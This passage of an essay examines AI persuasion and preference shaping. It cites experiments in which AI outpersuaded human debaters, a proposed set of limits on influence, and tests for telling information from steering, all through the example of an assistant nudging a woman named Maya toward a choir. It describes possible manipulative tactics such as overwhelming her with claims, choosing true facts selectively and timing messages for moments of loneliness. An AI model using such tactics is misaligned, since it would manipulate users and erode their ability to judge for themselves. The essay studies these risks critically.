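The risk is larger because AI systems are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI systems moved ratings by 12.9 points and champion-level debaters moved them by 8.3, even though the debaters had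 researched the topics and could win cash prizes.

Talking to the AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by almost 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

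Other assistants may not persuade people this strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to persuade, and most of the conversations were about public policy, on which many people have no personal experience. Maya knows more about her own Thursdays than many people know about those policies. Still, the results are a good reason for the assistant to keep its messages short. If it sends her 37 true facts about choirs, she may give in because there are so many, or because she is too tired to think of replies.

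Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers did not measure attitudes a few days later, so we don't know whether waiting until the weekend would be long enough for Maya. Waiting is also an imperfect test, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

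A calculation shows how little agreement can prove. The assistant starts out thinking there is a 57 per cent chance that Maya would prefer the choir. Suppose its arguments are so effective that 80 per cent of people say yes after hearing them, whether or not they would enjoy singing. Her yes then tells it nothing, and the chance remains 57 per cent. But suppose a few plain facts lead 70 per cent of those who would enjoy it to say yes, and only 30 per cent of those who would not. Her yes would then raise the chance to

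(0.57 × 0.70) / (0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.30) = 0.76

The persuasive assistant gets more people to agree, but the other one learns more when somebody does.

### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose safeguards for AI systems that change what people want. They assume that some influence is unavoidable, since even the order in which an assistant presents two options can affect which one a person chooses. An AI would therefore try to improve a person's well-being, but only within five constraints.

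What Kanwal and Tran call inner coherence means that the AI should not set Maya's immediate wants against her longer-term values. Reflective endorsement means that she should still approve of what happened when she looks back. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI may change her preferences. Epistemic integrity forbids making her less accurate about facts that affect those preferences. Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. This favours a trial, after which she can still join or refuse.

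To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the AI with her expected preferences under a baseline. They add up the differences over time and require the total to stay within a budget *B*. They also limit the difference at any one time. Suppose Maya's wish to join would stay at 20 out of 100 for three weeks if the assistant only passed on the invitation. With the assistant's help, it would be 25, then 35, then 40. The differences are 5, 15 and 20, which add up to 40. A budget of 50 would allow this if each difference was also within its limit, but a budget of 30 would not.

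Either flattery or learning that the choir has no solos could produce exactly these numbers. A limit on influence can therefore reduce the harm from manipulation without showing whether any took place. A strict limit would also prevent some honest corrections.

Reflective endorsement cannot fill this gap on its own, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's final preferences, which the AI may have shaped. If the assistant talked Maya into valuing the choir, she might later approve of that. Epistemic integrity excludes lies, but a misleading selection of true facts goes unnoticed unless someone measures the belief it distorts. For example, an assistant could give Maya a false idea of her chances by truthfully describing the happy newcomers who stayed and leaving out those who left.

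The constraints therefore work better together than separately, but they are far from usable. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch and do not test it. They do not specify how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be or which baseline to use. A school might compare an AI with a human tutor, for example, but no intervention would be a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences reflect an addiction. They also argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. By that standard, an assistant that has handled Maya's messages for ten years needs closer supervision than a website she visits once.

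### Telling information from steering

The assistant is steering Maya, not just informing her, if its choice of facts depends on the answer it favours. A change in her answer is not enough to show this. If the assistant thinks she would enjoy singing, as it does now, it should still tell her how many newcomers leave. If it thought she would hate the choir, it should still tell her that there are no solos. A developer can check this by giving two copies of the assistant opposite estimates of whether she would enjoy the choir and comparing what they write to her.

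The assistant can also tell Maya why it is sending a message. "You mentioned a solo, and the choir doesn't have any" works just as well if she knows why the assistant sent it. But telling her that it timed a message for a moment when she sounded lonely would probably stop the message from working.

With many users, a developer can test whether the assistant makes forecasts more accurate. The developer could randomly give some people the assistant's help and others only the invitation, record everyone's forecasts, and compare them with how much people enjoy a trial evening. Good information should raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, whereas steering would raise even the forecasts of people who then have a miserable time. The topic lists in *Keep Talking* did well by this standard, because they brought predictions closer to experience while the experience stayed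 much the same.

The number of people who join is a worse measure, because if most newcomers dread choirs too much, accurate information would also lead more of them to join. Comparing predictions with experience only among people who choose to go leaves a gap too, since those who still refuse never find out whether they were right. The developer could reduce this gap by paying a random selection of willing people to attend one rehearsal, whatever they had predicted, but those who refused the payment would still be missing.

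As a simpler check, Maya can close the conversation, wait until Saturday, and explain to a friend in her own words why she now wants to go. If she says that she had expected a solo and there isn't one, she can check that with her colleague. If she remembers only that the assistant made a convincing case, she has good reason to wait before accepting.
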